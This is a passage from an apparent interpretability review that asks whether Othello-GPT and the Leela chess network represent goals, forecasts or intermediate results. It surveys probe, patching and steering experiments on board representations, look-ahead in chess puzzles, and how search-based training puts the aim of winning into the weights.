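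A network trained to predict human moves could use strategic features, such as which side controls the corners, because those features influence what players do. It might even represent what a player is trying to do. That would be a represented goal in one sense, but it would be the player's goal, and the network would represent it in the same way as the colour of a disc. Chess models trained on human games raise the same difficulty.

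### A model trained on players with different habits

Baldwin tested something close to this by giving the players artificial preferences. Each of 5 million new games had a "player type", one of the four corners of the board. The program chose the legal move ranked closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move the other 20%. A network trained on these games learned to identify the bias early in a game. After a few moves favouring the top left, it gave high probability to more such moves.

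A linear probe predicted the player type from the network's middle layers with 99% accuracy. But discs gather in the favoured corner, so much of that accuracy could come from the board position alone. As a control, Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on a network that had learned only from unbiased games, and that probe reached 93%. Only the six-point difference is evidence that the new network represents player type separately from the layout of the discs.

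The edits were less successful. Baldwin tried to change the type from top left to top right by adding the probe's direction at several layers. In the example shown, the legal move closest to the top right became the most probable, but the network still preferred the old top-left move to the remaining legal moves. No setting fully reversed the preference from top left to bottom right. With stronger edits, the network gave similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not.

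Changing the player type also immediately disrupted the network's representation of the board, which later layers repaired. Either the network did not separate player type from the board, or the probe had picked up both. Editing the board interfered less with the player type. When Baldwin flipped the disc on C2 from black to white, the network kept its top-left bias.

Player type is closer to a represented goal than anything in the original network. Under the rules, all legal moves are equally valid, but player type varies from game to game and affects which legal move the network ranks first. For the same board, the correct prediction can differ between a top-left game and a bottom-right game. If a goal were just an internal variable that changes which move the network ranks first, player type would probably count.

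There are two reasons not to go that far. First, the type describes how a separate program generated the moves, and the network infers it from the moves so far. If the program switched corners halfway through a game, an accurate predictor would switch too, whereas an agent that wanted the top-left corner would have no reason to give it up. Second, the type is closer to a habit than to an attempt to reach an outcome. The program used a fixed ranking of squares, without looking ahead or checking whether it was gaining control of a corner, so a network can predict its moves without representing any result that the player is trying to bring about.

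### Does the network really have a world model?

The Othello results are a useful contrast to claims about goals only if the board representation itself withstands scrutiny. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises a doubt by proposing that the network assembles the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. Roughly, one rule is that if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer. The represented state of a tile often switches back and forth between layers, as one would expect if imperfect rules were adding and subtracting evidence.

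The network also turns the board into moves piecemeal. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. In three of the middle and later layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move covered about three quarters of the patterns.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network doesn't rely only on its board representation. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Their edits to the board representation still worked in those positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside the shortcuts.

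Local rules don't clearly count against a world model. A commenter on the heuristics report pointed out that an ordinary legal-move checker also performs a long series of small checks, which might look like a mass of unrelated rules if a machine ran them all at once. Another noted that a transformer can't feed its finished board from one move into the calculation of the next, so it can't simply update the board move by move. The researchers say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules. A world model in the sense used here only has to let someone recover the board and has to affect the output, and a bag of heuristics can do both. It does undermine the stronger idea that the network contains a general simulator of Othello.

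Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, present a more serious challenge. They ask what a trained network carries over to a new task. For Othello, they give every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a small set of labelled move lists, and see which labels it gives to new lists. They repeat this with many different labellings. Let *m*(*x*) be the network's label for move list *x*, and φ(*x*) the board that the list leads to. They define two scores, which for these labels amount to

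respecting state = *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) ),

distinguishing state = 1 − *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) ).

A network that generalises from boards should give the same label to two move lists that reach the same board (respecting state), and often give different labels to lists that reach different boards (distinguishing state). Both scores are necessary because a network that labelled every list 1 would get a perfect score of 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it.

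Vafa and colleagues find that the Othello networks have only a weak tendency to generalise by board and a stronger one to generalise by the set of legal next moves. If two different boards allow the same moves, the networks tend to treat them as equivalent in the new task.

This limits what the probes and edits established but doesn't overturn it. Li and colleagues scored their edits only by legal moves, so they showed that the network uses the board to predict legal moves, but not that it uses the board for anything else. It may compute the board in its middle layers and keep mostly the legal moves by the end. Another of Baldwin's experiments is consistent with this. He replaced all 512 activations at one layer with numbers calculated from the board of a different game. In about 28,000 trials, the predictions matched the new board best when he did this after the fourth or fifth layer. Replacing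 the activations later overwrote what the network had already computed towards finding the legal moves.

Yuan and Søgaard claim to have considerably stronger evidence for the world model than the earlier studies, but their main test doesn't support this. They look for a linear map that aligns one language model's activations with another's, and report similarities between 69% and 97% for pairs of models. This compares the models with each other, not with the true board. Two models could align because both encode the number of moves played, for example. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time, so what they share can't be a very accurate representation of the legal moves.

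Their move predictions are more informative. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1% for one move, but rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% for two moves in a row. A model that represents the current board well enough to list the legal moves can still be less accurate at continuing the game.

### Changing the rules

Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on pairs of games. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a captured line flip, and in another, captured discs disappear. The researchers could edit a network's representation of one game's board nearly as well with a probe trained on the other game as with a probe trained on the same game, so the networks had reused much of one board representation. In a third pair, the rules were the same but the researchers had scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated,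 with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. The same treatment raises random directions to only 0.68. The representation evidently depends on the structure of the game and not just on the symbols that name the moves.

One edit in these experiments superficially resembles a value edit. Many opening sequences are legal both in standard Othello and in the variant with fewer flips, but produce different boards in each, so the network must keep track of which game is being played. Adding a direction for the variant at the fifth layer shifted the network's predictions towards the variant's moves, while probes could read the variant's board about as well as before. In a stronger version of the experiment, Chawla and colleagues steered a small circuit spanning the fourth and fifth layers and looked only at moves legal in just one of the two games.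 Standard Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48 before the edit, 0.68 after steering towards standard Othello, and 0.01 after steering towards the variant.

The edit changes which rules the network treats as in force, and those rules are part of the world model, not the goal. A successful goal edit would also leave the board representation unchanged and alter which move ranks highest, so a researcher who checked only the board would mistake this edit for a goal edit. The check has to cover everything the network represents that bears on the decision, including the rules.

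### Applying the four tests

The goal-swap test can't be applied to the original network, because random players have no goals. Comparing it with the championship version doesn't help much, because the amount of data changed along with the players' aims. In Baldwin's network, the representation of player type should differ between games with different types of player, even when the boards are identical. The network would then technically pass the test, but the test can't rule out that the representation only describes the players whose moves the network predicts, rather than a goal of the network's own.

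The transfer test suggests that these edits change a belief rather than a goal. An edit to E6 is meant to change only the disc on E6, as a change of belief about that square would. In practice, an edit can also change other discs. When Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, the represented disc on B2 flipped too, which wrongly lowered the probability of a legal move. The lower probability was still consistent with the altered board representation, and nothing suggests that the edit made discs or corners more desirable in general.

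Board edits necessarily fail the survival test because they are meant to change what the network represents. The attempt to edit player type also fails, because it unintentionally scrambled the network's representation of the board. The game-switching edit preserved that representation but not the information about which game was being played.

Testing in both directions requires a quantity that could represent how much the network favours an outcome. Random games don't provide one, because every legal move has the same target probability whatever its consequences. The player-type direction is the closest substitute, but increasing it flattened the predictions before it fully reversed the preferred corner.

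## Chess: future moves represented inside Leela's policy network

Training on random games didn't teach Othello-GPT to prefer one legal move to another, whereas Leela learned to match the results of searches for winning moves. A chess move is often good only because of a move that comes later, so it would help Leela to represent where a line of play leads. Jenner and colleagues found that in certain puzzles, Leela's choice of move depends on information about the move it would make on its next turn. This information looks more like a goal than a representation of an Othello disc's colour does, but it could also be a prediction or a step in a calculation.

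### Squares as tokens

Leela treats each square of the board the way a language model treats a token, one of the short pieces of text it processes. Each square has its own activations, so a researcher can overwrite those for one square without overwriting the other 63.

Attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, which sets how much information the first square receives from the second. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, so one forward pass uses about 1.5 million of these weights. Researchers can ablate any of them, meaning set it to zero, and see how the output changes.

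At the end of the pass, Leela scores a move from square *s* to square *t* using only the final activations at those two squares:

score(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*h*ₛ) · *b*(*h*ₜ).

Here *a* and *b* are small networks that each turn a square's activations into a new list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Leela then converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. The last layer has to keep information about the present move on that move's squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers keep information about a future move on the future move's squares. The design doesn't require this, so the experiments could have proved the guess wrong.

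### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves belong to the player whose turn it is, and the second is the opponent's reply. In their main example, White first moves a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, because White's queen stops the black king from escaping to g8. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

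A network that only counted pieces would reject the knight move because it gives up the knight. To choose that move, Leela must either recognise this kind of position or take the rook move into account.

The corrupted copy of this position has a small change on h6, a square that the rook's attack from h4 must cross to reach the king. The researchers patch activations from this copy into the original run, one square and layer at a time. In early layers, overwriting h6 does the most damage, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the most important square is g6, where the knight lands, also as expected, since Leela computes the knight move's score partly from g6. But in the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook would give checkmate a turn later.

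### How the researchers chose the puzzles

Leela may not look ahead in every position, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides, and kept those that met three conditions:

- A much smaller and weaker network gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
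- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there is one obvious reply.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. To make a corrupted copy of each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the positions that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network's, then used the one that changed the weak network's output least.

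This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects are generally much weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, so the averages describe sacrifices better than chess tactics in general.

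The selection also assumes a goal, because the researchers define the "correct" line as the one that wins. They use this standard to decide which squares to overwrite, which move's probability to measure and which answers to train the probe on. If someone trained a chess network to lose as quickly as possible, the same experiments, run on lines that lose quickly, might well find look-ahead in that network too. Researchers could test a network for both kinds of line, but they would mostly learn what they could already tell from its moves.

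The results can be restated without mentioning winning. Leela assigns at least 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line, so it would choose those moves if given the later positions. The experiments can therefore be read as testing whether Leela's present choice depends on a representation of its own later choice. This is a good test for look-ahead, but it doesn't show what goal the look-ahead serves.

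Jenner and colleagues had a practical reason to keep only the puzzles that Leela solves. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may be looking ahead along some other line, but they point out that this would be hard to demonstrate without knowing which line.

### Overwriting the squares of later moves

The researchers measured the effect of each edit in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is Leela's probability for the winning first move. Overwriting the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

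For comparison, they found the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These squares lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%. Leela evidently depends on something stored at the square where its next move would land, though it might not represent a move.

### Cutting the links between squares

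If information about the third move affects the choice of the first, it has to get from one move's target square to the other's. The researchers overwrote the output of one attention head at a time and found that the twelfth head in the twelfth layer (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this would be the link from h4 to g6.

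Setting that single weight, one of 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. In most puzzles the effect was smaller. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect, except in puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares. There, the other weights together mattered more than the single weight. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do a different job in those puzzles.

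Other heads seem to work out the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights link squares a knight's move apart, 27 such heads for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, they cut every link that carries information out of h4 in the rook heads, except the one back to the square the rook came from. This should let Leela represent the rook move but not what the rook would attack from h4.

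They tried this on puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning first move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect. This is the most informative of the interventions because it shows that the type of piece matters, not just the square. A general marker that h4 is important would not explain why the rook heads matter when the piece is a rook.

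### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Let *t*₁ be the first move's target square and *t*₃ the third move's. The probability that the probe gives to each square *y* is

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax( (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*ₜ₁) + *c* ),

where *h*ᵧ is the list of activations at square *y*, *h*ₜ₁ is the list at the first move's target, and *U*, *V* and *c* are numbers that the probe learns. A second probe of the same form then picks the square that the piece comes from.

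The probes were trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. Their accuracy in predicting the third move's target square peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Accuracy this high is possible only because each puzzle has one best line and an obvious reply. In an ordinary position, the third move would depend on the opponent's reply.

The probe and intervention results together are strong evidence that in many of these positions Leela chooses its move partly based on a later move. The interventions also lower Leela's estimate of its winning chances.

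Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and reserve the word "search" for a procedure that compares several lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it checked one promising line and played a safe move whenever that line turned out badly. They don't describe the algorithm behind the look-ahead, and they studied only unusually tactical positions and traced only one line per puzzle.

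### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Overwriting the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though by very different amounts. Overwriting the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe could read that move from Leela only slightly better than from a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

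Leela seems to use some of the same components for moves at different distances ahead. The head L12H12 responds most when a piece moves to a square, the opponent moves to that same square, and the next move goes somewhere else. It does so for moves one to three and moves three to five, with weaker evidence for moves five to seven. The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. Some types of puzzle don't fit the pattern, and Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

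Cruz also selected, from more than four million puzzles, about 600 with two rival lines, A and B. Leela assigned the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and each line had a clear continuation. Overwriting the target of B's *third* move often raised the log odds of A's *first* move, and vice versa. Leela must therefore be using information about the later moves of both lines in the same forward pass.

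It is less clear whether Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves sum to one, so anything that lowers the probability of B's first move will tend to raise that of A's. Two separate calculations, each supporting its own first move, would therefore produce the same result as one that weighed the lines against each other. Cruz found that L12H12 handled the two lines independently in these puzzles. The groups were also small (36 to 111 puzzles each), and the effects were weaker than in puzzles with a single best line.

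Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar result with a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into simpler units and traced which ones influenced each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, which fits a network that scores each move separately. This analysis covers more than the single line of play that Jenner and colleagues studied. However, parallel pathways don't necessarily amount to search, since the network may combine them only when it turns scores into probabilities.

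### Forecast, intention or intermediate result

Suppose Leela represents the rook's move to h4 before it moves the knight. This representation could be at least three things. It could be a **forecast**, a kind of belief about what will happen in the game. It could be an **intention**, where the network favours getting the rook to h4 and moves the knight for that purpose. Or it could be an **intermediate result**, a value computed on the way to the answer, like the digit carried in addition. The network's calculation could use the fact that a rook on h4 would give checkmate once the pawn has gone, whether or not the rook ever goes there.

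Leela's own next move can't be used to distinguish a forecast from an intention, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which Leela would go on to play the winning third move. An accurate forecast of that move and an intention to make it therefore correspond to the same square. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies a chess network that learned to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes, so its forecasts can differ from good moves.

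An intention in the ordinary sense also lasts until the time comes to act, but Leela carries nothing over from one move to the next. If Black captures the knight, Leela receives the new position and computes the rook move from scratch. An intention to play the rook to h4 could therefore exist only within one forward pass, as part of what makes the knight move score well. It would be an intention only in a weak sense, and hard to distinguish from an intermediate result.

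The three readings make different predictions about the opponent's reply and about lines that Leela doesn't choose.

| Reading | Leela's own next move | The opponent's reply | A line Leela doesn't choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Represented | Represented | Absent or weak |
| Intention | Represented | Not represented as something intended | Absent |
| Intermediate result | Represented | Represented if the calculation needs it | Represented if Leela calculates it |

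The last column gives some support to the third reading. Cruz noticed that L12H12 still favours the link from the third move to the first in the winning line when Leela prefers a different first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) also finds the winning third move represented in many puzzles where Leela plays something else. Leela can't be intending the third move of a line it doesn't start, and that move is also a poor forecast of the game. It makes sense as the result of checking what would happen if the line were played.

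### The opponent's reply

The opponent's reply is the best way to distinguish a forecast from an intention. When the network is playing White, a forecast of the game has to include Black's best reply, but a network that represented only moves that were good for White would leave it out.

Jenner and colleagues found that overwriting the squares of the second move had no unusual effect. The first two moves usually share a target square, but the second move's target square didn't stand out even in puzzles where the two differ. In those puzzles, cutting the link from the third move's target to the second's had even less effect than cutting the link to the first's. Cruz got the same result for the second and fourth moves in every type of puzzle where the opponent's target square was distinct.

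In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, however, Cruz's probes could read the opponent's target squares from Leela's activations with high accuracy, although they did worse on the opponent's fourth move than on the player's fifth. Some of this accuracy comes from the board alone, since probes on the random-weights network also did notably well on the second move. Leela still seems to hold information about the opponent's reply, and Cruz suggests that it may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time would miss.

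This difference can't be taken as a sign of intention, with Leela's own moves driving its choice and the opponent's only represented, because the experiment would probably miss a representation of the opponent's reply even if it were important. Jenner and colleagues mention two possible reasons for their result: the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and losing information about the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

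A small example makes the second reason clearer. If a player assumes that the opponent will answer well, a move is worth only as much as the opponent's best reply leaves:

value(move) = the lowest value(reply) among the opponent's replies.

If Black has two replies, which leave White with a 90% and a 100% chance of winning, White's move is worth 90%. An edit that deletes Black's better reply from the calculation raises the move's value to 100%. The researchers were looking for edits that lower the probability of the winning move, and deleting the reply would not do that.

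The puzzles were chosen to have an obvious reply by the opponent, which makes a null result even more likely. Cruz says this keeps the opponent's choices from confounding a study of the player's own look-ahead. The restriction is sensible for that purpose, but it removes most of the positions where predicting the reply would make a difference.

A more telling experiment would use tempting moves that only one reply refutes. If erasing information about that reply made Leela play the tempting move, that information would have a causal role that an intention can't explain. Nobody in these studies ran that experiment, though there are hints of what it might find. In one position, Lin and colleagues found that information about which squares an enemy rook defends fed into Leela's assessment of a queen move. But that information describes the present board and doesn't predict a move. Jenner has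 also mentioned an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the paper doesn't include it.

The evidence from the opponent's reply is inconclusive. The probes are evidence against the idea that Leela represents only moves it favours, but the patching results neither confirm nor rule out that it relies on a forecast. The most plausible reading is that most of these representations are intermediate results, though the evidence for that comes mainly from lines that Leela doesn't choose.

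### Why Jenner doubts that Leela has a goal to find

Jenner has written that his main motivation for the project was to practice understanding a complicated algorithm at a high level, without tracing every part of the network, rather than to find goals or even search. Two smaller reasons were to obtain a real example of learned search for others to study, and to find out whether search arises in a network that nobody designed to show it. He also thought the project would be fun.

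He had assumed that finding evidence of look-ahead would require understanding a good deal of how Leela works. Finding it was surprisingly easy even with very little understanding, and he now considers the results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety.

His reason is about how goals are represented. Much of the safety concern about learned search involves a system with a compact, explicit representation of its objective that a general search procedure uses. Changing that representation would make the same search pursue a different goal. Jenner didn't look for such a representation in Leela but thinks it quite unlikely to be there. Any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and it could work without representing the objective of winning.

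For example, a head could pass along the information that the rook gives checkmate on h4, and later layers could then raise the score of the knight move. Those layers would favour checkmate because of their trained weights. No activation would have to represent checkmate as good, just as the maze agent doesn't need a number for the value of cheese if that value never changes.

### Applying the four tests

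These experiments changed the position while keeping the aim of winning fixed, so they did not run the goal-swap test on Leela. The information at h4 changed in a way that mattered to the choice of move, as it should if it describes what is possible on the board. Training Leela to lose would presumably change the represented third move too, but it would also change any intermediate result that belonged to a different line. A fair test would therefore need positions in which winning and the alternative aim call for the same line of play.

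An edit to Leela's values should transfer between puzzles, but these patches have to be chosen for each one, and neither weakens its pursuit of checkmate in general. Overwriting h4 matters in the knight puzzle because the rook moves there later, and in another puzzle a different square matters. Cutting the link in L12H12 has an effect across many puzzles, but the researchers first have to identify which two squares to unlink in each one.

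The survival test gives a misleading result. Overwriting h4 replaces information about the position, so it fails the test, as a belief edit would. Cutting the link from h4 to g6 leaves the activations at h4 untouched in that layer. Leela still has the information about the rook move and sometimes abandons the knight move anyway, as one would expect from a value edit. But the edit only stops that information from reaching g6, where Leela uses it. A component can therefore pass this test because it carries information to the decision, without representing a goal.

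Almost all of these edits test only one direction, by weakening the winning move. Cruz's edits did make one line more likely, but by damaging its rival. An experiment could instead strengthen the rook move's representation in positions where the move doesn't give checkmate. If Leela then sacrificed the knight, the edit might have made the rook's arrival on h4 attractive in itself, or it might have made Leela represent a checkmate that wasn't there. The second explanation seems likelier, and the choice of move alone couldn't rule it out.

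## Where the aim of winning enters a chess network

If Jenner is right that Leela's policy network has no compact representation of winning, its training is the obvious candidate to explain why its moves tend to win. During training, a search favours winning moves and the network learns to copy the search.

### How Leela learns to win

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process that Leela's developers took over from an earlier system, AlphaZero. The network starts with random weights and plays games against itself, with a search choosing each move. Training then adjusts the network's policy output to predict how the search divided its visits among the legal moves, and its value output to predict whether the game ended in a win, a draw or a loss. The improved network guides the searches in the next round of games.

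For the policy output, training minimises

loss = −Σ *n*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *n*(*a*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a* and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move. If the search spent 800 of its 1,000 visits on a rook move, the target for that move is 0.8. Nothing in the formula refers to winning. If the search had spent those 800 visits on a blunder, the same training would teach the network to blunder.

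The value output's training refers to winning but doesn't favor it over losing. A correct, confident forecast of a loss scores as well as a correct, confident forecast of a win. The value output is therefore a prediction. When it doesn't match the world, the mistake is in the prediction, as with the inventory in Anscombe's example.

### How a search turns the prediction into a standard

The preference for winning comes in when the search uses the forecast, in a way that Sandmann and colleagues set out in detail. At each new position, the search takes the value output's probability of a win and subtracts its probability of a loss. It averages the result into its record of every move that led there, reversing the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. It then explores the move with the highest

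*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy output's probability for *a*, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to *a*, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves, and *c* sets how readily the search explores.

Suppose *c* = 2 and *N* = 100. A quiet move has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.1, so it scores about 0.25. A sacrifice has a policy probability of 0.05, 9 visits and an average result of 0.6, so it scores 0.7 and the search explores it next. If a programmer reversed the sign of *Q*, the scores would be about 0.05 and −0.5, and the search would explore the quiet move next because that move is less likely to win. The network's weights and forecasts are the same in both cases.

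A search that reversed the sign of the value output would probably not be very good at losing. That output was trained on games in which both sides tried to win, so it forecasts the result if both continue to do so.

The search also scores checkmates and draws exactly, without using the network. In the first round of training, the network's forecasts are still meaningless, so only these scores and the results of finished games distinguish good play from bad. Leela's network also estimates how many moves remain in the game. The search's formula can use this estimate to add a small bonus for shorter wins, so the preference for them comes from the search rather than the network.

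A chess network's forecasts can be used to choose moves without a full search. Monroe and colleagues tested two versions of one newer Leela network. The first played the move with the highest policy probability. The second ran the network on the position after each legal move and played the move with the best forecast. The second version reached a rating of 2466 on the Elo scale of chess strength, compared with 2374 for the first, and solved 97.2% of a set of puzzles, compared with 93.5%. The rule "pick the move with the best forecast" is a short piece of code outside the network, and it was enough to make play based on the forecasts stronger than play based on the policy output.

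### How training puts the standard into the weights

A training process can use the forecast in a similar way. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a Leela network that had learned to imitate searches and trained it further on games that it played against itself without any search. Let *v* be the forecast probability of a win plus half that of a draw, for the player whose turn it is. After each move from position *s* to position *s*′, they computed

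*A* = (1 − *v*(*s*′)) − *v*(*s*).

The formula subtracts the opponent's *v* from 1 because the opponent moves next. If *v* was 0.6 before the move and the opponent's *v* is 0.3 after it, then *A* = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Training makes moves with a positive *A* more likely and moves with a negative *A* less likely. With the paper's preferred method, the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to about 94.8%, and its rating rose by 12 to 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

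After such training, the policy output favours winning moves even without search. But as with legal-move prediction in Othello-GPT, the aim of winning may lie entirely in the weights, with no activation for a researcher to edit.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then drops

One way to look for an aim inside the network is to find positions where different parts of it favour different moves. Jenner and colleagues had left such positions out by keeping only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues looked for them with a method called the logit lens. They stopped all layers after a chosen one from adding anything to the activations, then used the policy output to choose a move. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of provisional choices.

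In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept these puzzles and required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

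The evidence for look-ahead mostly replicated on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still gives the winning first move some probability, and overwriting the third move's target square again reduced it by an unusually large amount. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single link in head L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

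Whether look-ahead put the winning move on top in the intermediate layers is less certain. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles with look-ahead in which the winning move was the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 links did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in another head as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on look-ahead's role, because the information may travel by other routes, but simpler pattern recognition could account for some of the remaining puzzles.

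### What the late layers favour

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves sacrificing material. Most of the winning moves are checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

To describe this shift, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. Each formula gives a position a score for something that chess players recognise, such as the safety of a king. For each layer's provisional choices, they computed

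preference for *c* = Σ *p*(*m*) × (*c* after move *m* − *c* before it),

where *c* is the score and *p*(*m*) is the probability of move *m* at that layer. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To steer the network, the researchers used ordinary games to calculate which change to the activations would most alter the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that Leela had solved before. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose the edit. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

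Sandmann and colleagues chose the Stockfish formulas as stand-ins for safety, and "safe" moves are also more often quiet, so they checked whether their edits simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices. Three of the four safety-related formulas worked better than their connection with those types of move would predict. The formula for the safety of Leela's own king did so only slightly.

### A second preference or a habit?

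Leela may have a second preference, for safety, that sometimes outweighs its preference for winning. Or it may play safe moves out of habit, because the search usually chose them in training. The network's forecasts seem at first to support the first explanation.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of a win before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Forecast probability of a win after the solution | 75.6% | 88.6% |
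| Share of visits a training search gives the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Puzzles where the second-to-last layer matches that search better than the last | 77.5% | 7.3% |

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the solution above the position after the move that Leela prefers. These ratings come from separate forward passes, in which the network receives the position *after* the move. In the pass where Leela chooses, the value output puts the chance of a win at only 21.6% on average. Choosing the quiet move therefore doesn't show that Leela has an aim besides winning, because the value output hasn't registered the win in that pass.

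The low forecast partly reflects Leela's own choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues compared it with an average of the forecasts after every legal move, weighted by how likely Leela was to play each one:

*V*(*s*) ≈ Σ *p*(*m*) × *V*(position after *m*).

The right-hand side gave an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%. The winning move contributed more than half of that 23.0%, although Leela gave it an average probability of only 16.9%. The value output therefore behaves like a forecast of a game in which Leela will probably not play the winning move, so it isn't independent evidence of what the network represents about the best move.

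The late shift generally helps Leela play well, but it goes wrong in a special class of positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search used in Leela's training, and it gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average. Training would have rewarded the winning move if these positions had come up. In the solved puzzles, the last layer usually brings Leela closer to the search's answer, which is its training target. In a tournament between the layers' provisional choices, the last layer rated about 600 points above the second-to-last.

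But even if the safety bias began as a useful shortcut, it could have become a preference. People who save money because it is useful sometimes come to care about having it for its own sake.

The forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate are more informative. They make up nearly half of the total, and about half of them need only one more move after the opponent's reply. An opponent who is about to be mated has no time to carry out a threat, so a preference for safety would give the network little reason to avoid a mate it had detected. Either the late layers don't make full use of the mate, or they favour something cruder than safety, such as keeping pieces. Both explanations fit a habit better than a considered preference for safe outcomes.

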